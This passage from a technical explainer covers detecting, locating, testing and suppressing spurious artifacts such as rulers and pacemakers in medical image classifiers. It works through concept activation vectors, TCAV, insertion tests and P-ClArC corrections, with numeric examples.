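| ResNet50, block 4 | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.54 | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.90 |
| ViT, last layer | 0.96 / 0.08 | 0.88 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.47 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.77 |

A CAV from any layer can easily find band-aids and brightness, but how well it finds pacemakers depends heavily on the layer. In ResNet50, average precision for pacemakers rises from 0.26 in the first block to 0.83 in the third. Early layers mostly respond to simple features such as edges, which are also common in chest X-rays without a pacemaker.

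The CAV beat the best neuron in 50 of the 54 comparisons. The difference was largest for brightness in VGG16's fourth and seventh layers, where the CAV scored 0.97 and 0.98 and the best neuron scored only 0.04 in each. In the fourth layer, the best neuron's AUC was 0.56, hardly better than chance. Extra brightness probably changes many neurons a little and none of them very much. Suppose it raises each of 100 neurons by a fifth of that neuron's standard deviation. No single neuron reveals the change. But if the neurons vary independently, their sum rises by two of its own standard deviations, because the random fluctuations partly cancel.

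There were also exceptions in which a single neuron scored higher than the CAV. In ResNet50's last block, one neuron scored 0.95 for pacemakers and the CAV only 0.77. In VGG16's last convolutional layer, one neuron scored 0.83 for timestamps and the CAV 0.43, although the CAV's AUC was 0.98. A CAV could match any neuron by giving all the others a weight of zero, so in these cases fitting the SVM produced worse weights. The SVM may have overfitted, which is a risk when there are many weights and few biased images. Once some labels exist, testing single neurons as well takes little extra work.

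These figures are probably better than a developer would get in the first round of the loop. Pahde and colleagues had artifact labels for whole collections, while a developer might start with ten images and a "clean" set that contains undiscovered artifacts.

*S²COPE* (2026) describes a way to find such images without an initial set of them. The method trains a generator to describe visual features in words. For a collection of 29,967 skin photographs, the descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although the researchers had not given the generator any information about coloured patches. They used patch labels only to choose which groups of descriptions to filter by. Of the images the filter selected, 95.5% contained an artifact, and it found 83.4% of all the images with one. The CAV rankings for band-aids look better, but they come from a different collection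 and use different measures. Descriptions would also be less useful for an artifact that is hard to put into words, such as a slight shift in brightness.

### Artifacts that nobody had labelled

Some apparent false positives near the top of the rankings did contain the artifact. Pahde and colleagues looked at images without an artifact label that scored higher than about 99% of the other unlabelled images. The example for rulers contained a ruler, the one for pacemakers contained a pacemaker, and the one for skin markers had barely visible ink. Earlier annotators had missed all three.

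Some photographs also scored high without containing the planted black circle or timestamp. They contained natural artifacts that resembled the planted ones. A vector for one artifact can therefore help find related artifacts that nobody was looking for.

Average precision counts all these images as errors, so the scores in the table are somewhat too low. It is unclear by how much, because the researchers showed individual examples but did not count the missing labels.

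### From a score to a place in the image

The same vector can show where in an image the artifact is. Layer-wise relevance propagation normally starts from a class score. To locate an artifact, Pahde and colleagues start it from the bias score instead. They multiply each neuron's activation by its weight in the CAV and use the products as the relevance at that layer:

$$R = a \circ h$$

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. For the activation (4, 1, 1) and the CAV (2, 0, 1), the products are (8, 0, 1), which add up to the bias score of 9. LRP then passes these products back to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image make the network's activation resemble that of an image with a ruler. It doesn't show whether the ruler affects the diagnosis, because the calculation leaves out the head.

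A threshold turns the heatmap into a mask, which marks each pixel as part of the artifact or not. Pahde and colleagues choose the threshold with Otsu's method, which splits the pixel values into two groups so that the values within each group are as similar as possible.

This procedure works less well for vision transformers, which lack a reliable method for passing relevance back to the pixels. The researchers instead divided each image into small regions of similar colour and estimated how much each region contributed to the bias score. The mask can only follow the borders of those regions, so it may not match the artifact's shape.

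*Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses a simpler method without a backward pass. It multiplies each neuron's grid of values by the neuron's weight, adds up the grids, and sets negative totals to zero. For example, if one neuron has the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 and a weight of 0.5, and another has the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a weight of −0.5, the totals are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the first position remains on the map. The method then rescales the map using typical values from the example images with and without the concept, so that maps of different images are comparable. The map has the same resolution as the layer's grid, which may be only 14 × 14.

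*ConEx* (2026) makes similar maps but leaves the backgrounds of example images out when computing its vectors, because they dilute the concept's direction. A developer who has masks for some rulers could also try computing a new vector from the rulers alone.

### How accurate are the masks?

Pahde and colleagues tested the masks on the planted timestamp and black circle because they knew exactly which pixels they had changed. They measured the share of the heatmap's relevance that fell on the artifact and the overlap between the computed mask and the true one. The overlap is the area that both masks cover divided by the area that at least one covers. If the true mask has 100 pixels, the computed one has 80, and they share 60, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5.

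| Network and layer | Timestamp: relevance on it | Timestamp: overlap | Circle: relevance on it | Circle: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, layer 10 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
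| ResNet50, block 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| ResNet50, block 4 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The timestamp masks from the middle layers are fairly good, with an overlap of up to 0.68. For the circle, the overlap never exceeds 0.16, because the networks respond only to its border while the true mask covers its whole area. If an artifact covers 40,000 pixels and the computed mask is a 5,000-pixel strip inside it, the overlap is 0.125, even though every pixel in the strip is correct. About half of the relevance also falls outside the true mask, possibly because only one side of an edge belongs to the artifact.

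Whether such a mask is good enough depends on its purpose. In 2023, Pahde and colleagues used masks to cut artifacts out of images and paste them into others, which takes more than a thin strip of border. Some retraining methods use masks to penalise attention to the artifact, and for these the border may be the part that matters.

The best layer for finding biased images is not always the best one for locating the artifact. In VGG16, the fourth layer gave the best ranking for timestamps but the worst masks. A good ranking only requires each image's total score to be right, but a good mask also requires that score to come from the right pixels.

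For band-aids, rulers, pacemakers and insertion tubes, the researchers show example masks but have no true masks to compare them with. Extra brightness covers the whole image, so there is no specific region to locate.

### What a ranking misses

The loop finds images that resemble the ones it started with. Suppose metal rulers change the activation by (2, 0) and transparent plastic ones change it by (0.2, 2). If all the confirmed images show metal rulers, the CAV is (1, 0). An otherwise average photograph then scores 2 with a metal ruler and 0.2 with a plastic one. If clean photographs score between −0.5 and 0.5, the score doesn't distinguish photographs with plastic rulers from clean ones, and the loop ends without anyone seeing a plastic ruler.

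Finding a single plastic ruler by chance doesn't help much. With 20 metal rulers and one plastic one, the average change is about (1.91, 0.10), and a plastic ruler's score rises only from 0.2 to 0.3. Starting a second loop with its own vector would be better.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, found that this kind of averaging is common. A single vector for a concept can lose its smaller variants even when it comes from only 50 to 100 images. They instead compute a vector for each image that separates the outlined object from its background, then group these vectors. This produced separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The average of each group can serve as a vector for that variant. A developer could group the confirmed biased images this way before starting the loop, but that would reveal only the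 variants already among them.

The vector for the planted black circle also led to a natural artifact that resembled the circle, which gives some reason for optimism. But in the SpRAy analysis, a different type of black circle formed its own cluster, so the network doesn't treat all black circles alike.

A shortcut can also depend on a property of the artifact other than its presence, such as its size. In 2023, Pahde and colleagues found such a shortcut in hand X-rays used to estimate bone age. Radiologists mark the side of the body with a lead letter "L". Because all hands appear at a similar size in the collection, the letter looks larger beside a young child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter's relative size. A vector computed from X-rays with and without the letter should find the letter, but it may not capture its size.

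One way to look for missed images is to check a random sample from the rest of the collection. If 300 randomly chosen photographs contain no ruler, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remaining photographs contain one. In a collection of 20,000, almost 200 photographs could still contain a ruler.

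## How can the vector show that the classifier relies on the artifact?

A CAV can rank images and locate rulers in them even if rulers have no effect on the diagnosis. Suppose two networks are identical up to a layer with two neurons, where the first neuron, *a*<sub>1</sub>, responds to lesions and the second, *a*<sub>2</sub>, responds to rulers. In both networks, adding a ruler to a certain photograph changes the activation from (1, 0) to (1, 2). Only the heads differ:

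| Network | Melanoma score | Score without the ruler | Score with the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2*a*<sub>1</sub> | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2*a*<sub>1</sub> + 3*a*<sub>2</sub> | 2 | 8 |

Both networks have the same CAV for "ruler", with the same bias scores and probe accuracy, but only the second network relies on rulers. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) explains that the probe's accuracy indicates whether a network encodes a concept, but that a separate test is needed to find out whether the network uses it.

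Networks like the first one are probably common. Pahde and colleagues started from networks already trained to classify images from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include rulers and band-aids. Such a network may be able to recognise a ruler before it is trained on skin photographs.

### Concept sensitivity and the TCAV score

The usual test measures how a class score changes when the activation moves a little in the direction of the CAV. Let *g<sub>k</sub>*(*a*) be the score that the head gives to class *k* for the activation *a*, and let *v* be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The gradient ∇*g<sub>k</sub>*(*a*) lists how fast the score rises as each neuron's activation increases. Kim and colleagues define the concept sensitivity of an image as

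$$S_k = \nabla g_k(a)^\top v$$

If *S<sub>k</sub>* is 2, a step of length 0.1 along the CAV raises the score for class *k* by about 0.2. The TCAV score is the share of class *k* images for which *S<sub>k</sub>* is positive.

Here is an example with five melanoma photographs and the CAV (0.6, 0.8). The gradients differ because the later layers are not linear.

| Image | Gradient of the melanoma score | Concept sensitivity |
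|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 5 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept nearly always pushes the prediction towards the class, and a score near 0 usually means it pushes the prediction away. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

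### Comparison with random images

A single high score proves little, because a vector computed from two sets of random images has a TCAV score too, and that score can be far from 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore compute the CAV many times, each time with different random images for comparison, and use a *t*-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. If ten runs have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, then

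$$t = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.1/\sqrt{10}} \approx 9.5$$

which is far above the value of about 2.3 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the average is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.4, *t* is only 0.4. For an artifact, a developer would vary the clean images instead. It also helps to compute some vectors from random images alone and compare their scores with the artifact's, as *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) did for the concept "dog".

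A statistically significant result can still be unimportant. With 500 runs, an average of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a *t* of 3.4. The test also can't detect an error that all the runs share, such as a vector for "ruler" that partly represents pale skin.

### What the distance from 0.5 leaves out

Pahde and colleagues measure a network's reliance on an artifact by how far the TCAV score is from 0.5:

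$$\Delta\text{TCAV} = |\text{TCAV} - 0.5|$$

The result ranges from 0, which they interpret as no sensitivity, to 0.5. It treats an artifact that lowers a class score the same as one that raises it, which makes sense because either can be a shortcut. But it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, a limitation of the TCAV score that Kim and colleagues acknowledged. If all the gradients in the table were a thousand times smaller, the TCAV score would still be 0.8.

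Strong effects can also cancel out. If a ruler greatly raises the melanoma score in half of the images and greatly lowers it in the other half, ΔTCAV is 0. The opposite error occurs when the sensitivity is exactly zero, because zero does not count as positive in the TCAV score. In the first network at the start of this section, the ruler has no effect on any image, so the TCAV score is 0 and ΔTCAV is 0.5, the highest possible value.

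Sensitivity also measures only the effect of a very small change in the activation, while a real ruler can change it a lot. Suppose a neuron in the head outputs *x* − 1 when its input *x* is above 1, and 0 otherwise. If a ruler raises the input from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 2. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so the sensitivity of the clean image doesn't reflect this increase. Finally, the test measures the effect on one class score at a time. If a ruler raises all the class scores equally, the sensitivity is positive but the prediction stays the same.

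Even the sign can be unreliable when the true sensitivity is close to zero. Schnoor and colleagues show that using more images makes the CAV more accurate but doesn't solve this problem. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, the estimates might typically be off by 0.1 with 100 example images and by 0.01 with 10,000, but half of them will be positive in both cases.

They propose replacing each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one. For image *i*, they divide the sensitivity *S<sub>i</sub>* by τ<sub>*i*</sub>, its standard deviation across CAVs from different samples of example images, and average the results over the *m* images of the class:

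$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each image's vote is best understood as the probability that its sensitivity is positive. An image with a sensitivity of 0.01 and a τ of 0.1 counts as 0.54, close to neutral. Counting images this way makes the score more stable, but the score still doesn't measure how much the artifact matters. With 900 times as many example images, τ would be 30 times smaller, and the same sensitivity would count as 0.999.

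### When the head is linear

In many networks, the last step is linear. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$g_k(a) = w_k^\top a + b_k$$

The gradient is then *w<sub>k</sub>* for every image, so every image has the same sensitivity, *w<sub>k</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*v*. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score can therefore only be 1 or 0. With weights of (3, 0.001) and a CAV of (0, 1), the sensitivity is 0.001 and the TCAV score is 1. ΔTCAV is always 0.5, whether the artifact dominates the prediction or hardly affects it. This applies, for example, to the last layer of ResNet50, after the network has averaged each neuron's grid of values. In such a layer, the sensitivity is more informative than the TCAV score because it retains the size of the effect.

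Aslam and colleagues also trained networks to tell blond hair from other colours in celebrity portraits, and computed the TCAV score of "necktie" for the class "not blond" 30 times per layer. In the last convolutional block of an Inception-v3 network, the scores obtained with SVMs averaged 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Only averaging and a linear step follow this block, so each score must have been 0 or 1, and the average and standard deviation are consistent with 16 ones and 14 zeros. Repeating the calculation could therefore have reversed the conclusion. With Pattern-CAVs, the score was 1 in all 30 runs, in this block and in every other layer they list for the three image networks.

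Agreement between runs shows only that the vector is stable, although the researchers take it as evidence that the Pattern-CAV found the right direction. Far fewer men than women in these portraits have blond hair, so a necktie vector that partly represented "man" would give the same result even if the network didn't use neckties at all.

### Relevance on the artifact

Another way to measure reliance is to compute a relevance map for the prediction and calculate the share of relevance that falls on the artifact. If 30% of the relevance for "melanoma" lies on a ruler, the ruler contributed substantially to that prediction. Unlike the TCAV score, this measure reflects the size of the contribution, and it doesn't require a CAV if someone has outlined the artifact by hand.

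Measuring the share of relevance that falls on an artifact requires an accurate outline of the artifact, so Pahde and colleagues could not use this measure for extra brightness. The share is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If an artifact covers 40% of the image, it receives 40% of the relevance even when the relevance is spread evenly. In one ResNet50 that Pahde and colleagues had corrected for the black circle, ΔTCAV was 0.00, but 42% of the relevance still fell on the circle. These two numbers alone are not enough to determine how much of the shortcut was left.

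The low ΔTCAV is weak evidence here that the network has stopped using the artifact, because the correction trained the network to be insensitive to changes along the CAV. A network can lose this sensitivity and still use the artifact in another way. In some vision transformers, the sensitivity disappeared but the shortcut remained.

### Inserting the artifact

The most direct test is to add the artifact to test images of every class and see whether the predictions change. Pahde and colleagues did this with the artifacts they had planted and measured the drop in accuracy. This test needs no vector, includes the whole network, and measures the artifact's effect on predictions, which is what matters in practice.

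A drop in average accuracy can understate the problem, however, because the artifact also turns some wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a test set has 100 melanomas and 100 moles, and a circle makes the network more likely to answer "melanoma":

| Images | Correct without the circle | Correct with the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 melanomas | 70 | 95 |
| 100 moles | 90 | 65 |
| All 200 | 160 | 160 |

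Average accuracy stays at 80%, although adding the circle changes at least 50 predictions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a better measure in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They take the clean images that the network does not assign to the artifact's class, add the artifact, and calculate the share that switch to that class. In the example, the network at first classifies 30 melanomas and 90 moles as moles. If every changed prediction goes from "mole" to "melanoma", 50 of these 120 images switch, for a score of 0.42.

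Inserting an artifact can also cause errors that have nothing to do with a shortcut, as the coloured patches did in the study by Nauta and colleagues. Counting only the predictions that switch to the class associated with the artifact helps rule this out. A developer can also insert an unrelated object of the same size, or run the same test on a network trained without the artifact.

A small effect is evidence against a shortcut only if the inserted artifact resembles the real ones. A network may ignore a ruler with a visible pasted edge but rely on real rulers. Some artifacts are also difficult to insert. A timestamp is easy to add, but a realistic pacemaker needs wires that run to the heart. Still, a well-made insertion test is stronger evidence of a shortcut than ΔTCAV or a relevance map, because it shows that the artifact changes the classifier's output.

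### Can these methods reveal an artifact that nobody suspects?

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation methods can reveal shortcuts. They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. For each task, they planted an artifact (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class.

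They then used the insertion score to confirm what the networks had learned. A network counted as relying on an artifact if more than 85% of the images switched to the artifact's class, and as normal if, for every artifact and class, fewer than 10% switched. They examined both kinds of network with four types of relevance map, with TCAV, and with a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction.

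They wanted to answer three questions:

- **Known artifact:** If the developer examines biased images, does the explanation point to the artifact?
- **Cause for concern:** If the developer examines only clean images, do the explanations from a network with a shortcut differ from those of a normal one?
- **False alarm:** Does the explanation also point to the artifact when the network doesn't use it?

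For relevance maps, the table shows visual similarity to an ideal map that marks only the artifact, on a scale where 1 means identical. The ranges cover the four types of map.

| Task | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, normal network | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

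The maps marked the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but they also marked it when the network did not. For dog breeds, they marked it almost equally in both cases. A high share of relevance on an artifact may therefore be a false alarm, at least with these four methods. The study did not include LRP, which Pahde and colleagues use. None of the maps reliably marked the blurred background.

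TCAV gave fewer false alarms. The researchers computed each concept's vector 100 times and compared the distributions of the scores. When they tested the artifacts themselves, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between the networks with shortcuts and the normal ones. A developer who didn't think to test the hospital tag would therefore miss the shortcut.

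Using segments of the images as concepts might avoid the need to think of the artifact first. But the segmentation software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples the researchers tried, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on an artifact. For classifiers that did, the median ratings were:

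| Explanation | Participants with a warning | Participants without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 2 | 3 |
| Relevance map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected these classifiers, though the explanations made the others somewhat more cautious.

These results support using TCAV to check whether a classifier relies on a visible artifact that someone has already identified. They are weaker evidence about methods such as SpRAy, which the researchers did not test and which can reveal an artifact before anyone suspects it. The failure with blur is more concerning, because TCAV missed it even though the developers knew exactly what to look for.

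### A reply to the study

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures in Adebayo and colleagues' study are hard to interpret. In a test on simple shapes, relevance maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-artifact measure, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal maps. On the cause-for-concern measure, most types of map for clean hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 between normal networks and those that relied on the tag. This low similarity could be a sign of the shortcut, but two normal networks might differ just as much.

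Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a network with a shortcut. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for testing. Guessing would be right half the time. On two collections of computer-generated shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 100% of the time with relevance maps and 57% to 74% with a concept-based method other than TCAV.

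On one collection, relevance maps gave an accuracy of at least 98% even for clean images from classes unrelated to the artifact. The researchers could see no sign of a shortcut in these maps, so explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that people overlook.

Developers can't yet use this to find unknown artifacts. The classifier learned from 70 networks with a particular planted shortcut and 70 without it, so developers would already need to know what the artifact is to build such a training set.

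## How can the artifact be suppressed without retraining?

The correction that takes the least computation leaves the network's weights unchanged and inserts one fixed calculation between the chosen layer and the head. Anders and colleagues introduced this method as Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC). It measures how far each activation extends along the artifact's CAV and replaces that amount with the average for clean images. The head then receives the same value along the CAV for every image, so it can't use that direction to tell images apart.

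If *v* is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and *z* is the average activation of the clean images, the corrected activation is

$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z$$

The first term removes the part of *a* that lies along *v*, and the second replaces it with the clean average's part. In an earlier example, a ruler changed an activation from (1, 0) to (1, 2), which raised the melanoma score 2*a*<sub>1</sub> + 3*a*<sub>2</sub> from 2 to 8. With *v* = (0, 1) and *z* = (1, 0), P-ClArC changes the activation back to (1, 0) and the score back to 2. Using the clean average is safer than setting the part along *v* to zero, because the head may never have received a zero there during training.

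The result depends on the direction. Suppose the clean average is (0, 0) and the artifact moves the activation to (1, 0). Projecting along (1, 0) gives (0, 0), as it should. A classifier CAV might instead point along (1, −1), which has to be divided by √2 to have length 1. The projection then gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

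Half of the artifact's effect is still there, and the second neuron, which never responded to the artifact, has changed too.

### The first experiments

Some artifacts are hard to paste into a photograph, so Anders and colleagues mostly added the CAV itself to the activations and checked whether P-ClArC reversed the effect. They used VGG16 networks to recognise objects, classify skin lesions, and classify faces as male or female. The artifacts were mannequin heads in pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl), band-aids beside ordinary moles, and shirt collars on men. The table shows average scores for the stoles and average probabilities for the other two.

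| Artifact | Class | Original | CAV added | CAV added, then P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mannequin head (layer 4) | Correct class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| | Stole | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Band-aid (layer 10) | Correct class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| | Ordinary mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Shirt collar (layer 10) | Female | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| | Male | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The test behind this recovery is too easy, because projecting along *v* cancels any added multiple of *v*, whatever *v* represents. A band-aid vector computed directly from the pixels did not represent anything specific to moles, yet P-ClArC still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83 with it. The skin lesion figures also come from training images.

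A test with coloured digits is more convincing because the researchers changed the images themselves. When half or all of the test digits had the artifact's colour, the corrected networks were more accurate than the uncorrected ones. Projecting along random vectors made the networks much less accurate.

Correction had mixed effects on the relevance maps of real photographs. In the skin photographs shown, correction at layer 10 moved relevance from the band-aids to the moles, while correction at layer 4 often reduced the relevance of the moles too. One artifact in the class "stole" was rounded picture corners, but every picture with such corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. Correction at layer 10 mainly suppressed the blue stole, and the corners gained relevance.

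The shirt collar correction went too far, lowering the average probability of "male" to 0.40 instead of returning it to 0.51. The collar vector, computed from pictures of men, also responded to uncovered ears and, in pictures of women, sometimes to a pearl necklace or long hair. For men, the correction fixed 8.4% of the errors but made 0.4% of the correct answers wrong. For women, it fixed 3.1% and made 0.9% wrong. Because the network was right 94% of the time before the correction, it lost more correct answers than it gained.

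### A rule to fall back on

P-ClArC needs an artifact that shifts activations along a single direction, and valid features that don't use that direction. The head must also have learned a valid rule it can use instead of the artifact. The toy classifier used only the artifact, so after a perfect correction removes that signal, its head gives the same answer for every image, and accuracy on the ordinary test set falls from 98% to 50%.

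A network can do better if it relies on the lesion whenever the artifact is absent. Delzer and Bender explain that P-ClArC needs no further training if the shortcut and the correct rule give the same answers for clean images. That condition plausibly holds for the planted black circles, which most melanomas in the training data lacked.

A network may still classify poorly after the artifact is suppressed. In a VGG16 trained on images with black circles, Pahde and colleagues found that P-ClArC greatly reduced the circle's relevance, but accuracy on images with circles remained poor. They explain that the network had no opportunity to learn another strategy. Anders and colleagues likewise describe P-ClArC as suppressing an artifact rather than unlearning it. They don't expect it to improve generalisation, but they consider it useful for estimating how well the network performs without relying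 on the artifact.

### Collateral damage

P-ClArC also changes clean images, unless they all have the same value along *v*. These changes can remove valid features, which is known as collateral damage.

This can happen even if the vector is exact. In the earlier example with six images, the artifact added (1, 0), and the clean activations were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), depending on the lighting. Projecting along the artifact's true direction turns them into (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3). The first neuron no longer varies with the lighting, and (2, 1) was originally the activation of a biased image. If the head detects the artifact by subtracting the second neuron from the first, it will now detect the artifact in a clean photograph.

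Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured how much clean images vary along artifact vectors. Along the vector for reflections in skin photographs, 500 clean images varied considerably. The highest values came from photographs with pale skin or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

They then suppressed band-aids, skin markers and reflections together. For several artifacts, the formula becomes

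$$a' = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z)$$

where the columns of *V* are the CAVs and *z* is the average of images with none of the artifacts. The middle factor prevents the correction from subtracting any overlap between the vectors twice.

On clean skin photographs, VGG16's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 63.8%, ResNet18's from 83.3% to 61.0%, and EfficientNet-B0's from 85.3% to 51.5%. Bareeva and colleagues also report the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity for each class and averages the results over the eight classes. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score fell from 82.0% to 8.5%, which is what it would score if it labeled every lesion an ordinary mole and 51.5% of the lesions were ordinary moles. Its F1 would then be 68% for moles and 0% for the other seven classes, so the corrected network had apparently stopped distinguishing between lesions.

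Poor example images don't explain this, because the researchers computed their Pattern-CAVs from pairs of images with and without a pasted artifact. These Pattern-CAVs were closer to the artifact's true effect than ones computed from ordinary photographs. For band-aids in EfficientNet-B0, the cosine similarity to the true effect was 0.45 with pairs and −0.08 with ordinary photographs. A developer who uses only the images in the collection could therefore get even worse results.

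Suppressing more artifacts can do even more damage. In computer-generated pictures of ten kinds of bird, the researchers placed up to ten background objects beside birds of one kind. Suppressing all ten objects reduced VGG16's accuracy on clean pictures from 91.8% to 4.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. In EfficientNet-B0, the vector for one object had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction of a kind of bird that had never appeared with it. Removing the object's direction therefore also removed much of what identified that bird.

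### Suppressing only when necessary

Bareeva and colleagues propose reactive P-ClArC as a remedy. The network first processes an image as usual. If a certain condition holds, the head runs again on an activation corrected to suppress only the relevant artifacts. Otherwise, the original prediction stands.

A developer could apply the correction only when the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, or only when a linear classifier detects the artifact in the activation. Other possible conditions are that the artifact is highly relevant to the prediction, that the prediction follows a known shortcut, or that an expert asks for the correction. Conditions on the class are useful when the same feature is valid for other classes. For example, a network might use striped hurdles as a sign of a horse, but it needs stripes to recognise a zebra.

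The researchers tested the first two conditions separately and together. The table shows accuracy in percent on clean skin photographs and on a set in which they added a reflection to every photograph.

| Network | Photographs | No correction | P-ClArC | Reactive, by class | Reactive, by detector | Reactive, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
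| | Reflection added | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| | Reflection added | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| | Reflection added | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

With both conditions, accuracy on clean photographs is within about one percentage point of the original, but a correction that never ran would also preserve it. Photographs with reflections are therefore the better test of whether the correction works. On these, using both conditions raises accuracy by 7.3 points for VGG16, 5.1 for EfficientNet-B0 and only 0.2 for ResNet18. Using the predicted class alone produces larger gains for all three networks.

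Pahde and colleagues got better results with ResNet50 and their planted artifacts. On clean images, plain P-ClArC scored 0.82 for skin lesions, 0.83 for the digestive tract and 0.72 for chest X-rays. The reactive version scored 0.87, 0.97 and 0.81, the same as the uncorrected networks. With the artifact in every image, the reactive version scored 0.60, 0.92 and 0.76, while the uncorrected networks scored 0.28, 0.62 and 0.44.

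### When the condition is wrong

If the detector misses an artifact, the shortcut remains active for that image. This probably explains VGG16's results with reflections, where correcting every photograph gave 56.8% accuracy and correcting only those the detector flagged gave 27.6%. The detector had been 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but the researchers allowed up to five clean images for each biased one. At that ratio, a detector that makes all its mistakes on biased images can miss 40% of them and still be 93.4% accurate. The added reflections may also have looked different from the real ones the detector had learned to detect.

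If the detector wrongly flags a clean image, the correction does the same collateral damage as plain P-ClArC. These false positives are most likely for clean images that resemble biased ones, such as photographs of pale skin, which the correction also changes a lot. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more artifacts but causes more false positives.

The predicted class can also be a poor condition for applying the correction. In another experiment with computer-generated birds, Bareeva and colleagues put a green box in a third of the pictures of one kind of bird and labelled those pictures as a second kind. ResNet18 learned to associate the box with the second kind. Plain P-ClArC lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 98.8% to 40.1%, apparently because the network now assigned every bird to the first kind. Correcting only when the network predicted the second kind also gave 40.1%,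 because it had predicted that kind for exactly the clean pictures that it misclassified after the correction. With the detector, accuracy was 97.6% on clean pictures and 97.0% on pictures with the box, up from 12.1%.

A harmful correction can still lower accuracy when a well-chosen condition limits where it is applied. In VGG16, plain P-ClArC reduced accuracy on pictures with the green box from 27.3% to 0%, and with the detector it was still only 3.0%. The correction can also remove valid features from images that do contain an artifact. On skin photographs with natural artifacts, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 58.9% under reactive P-ClArC with both conditions. Part of that fall may come from losing the shortcut, which leads to the correct class on many of these photographs.

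### Other ways to erase a direction

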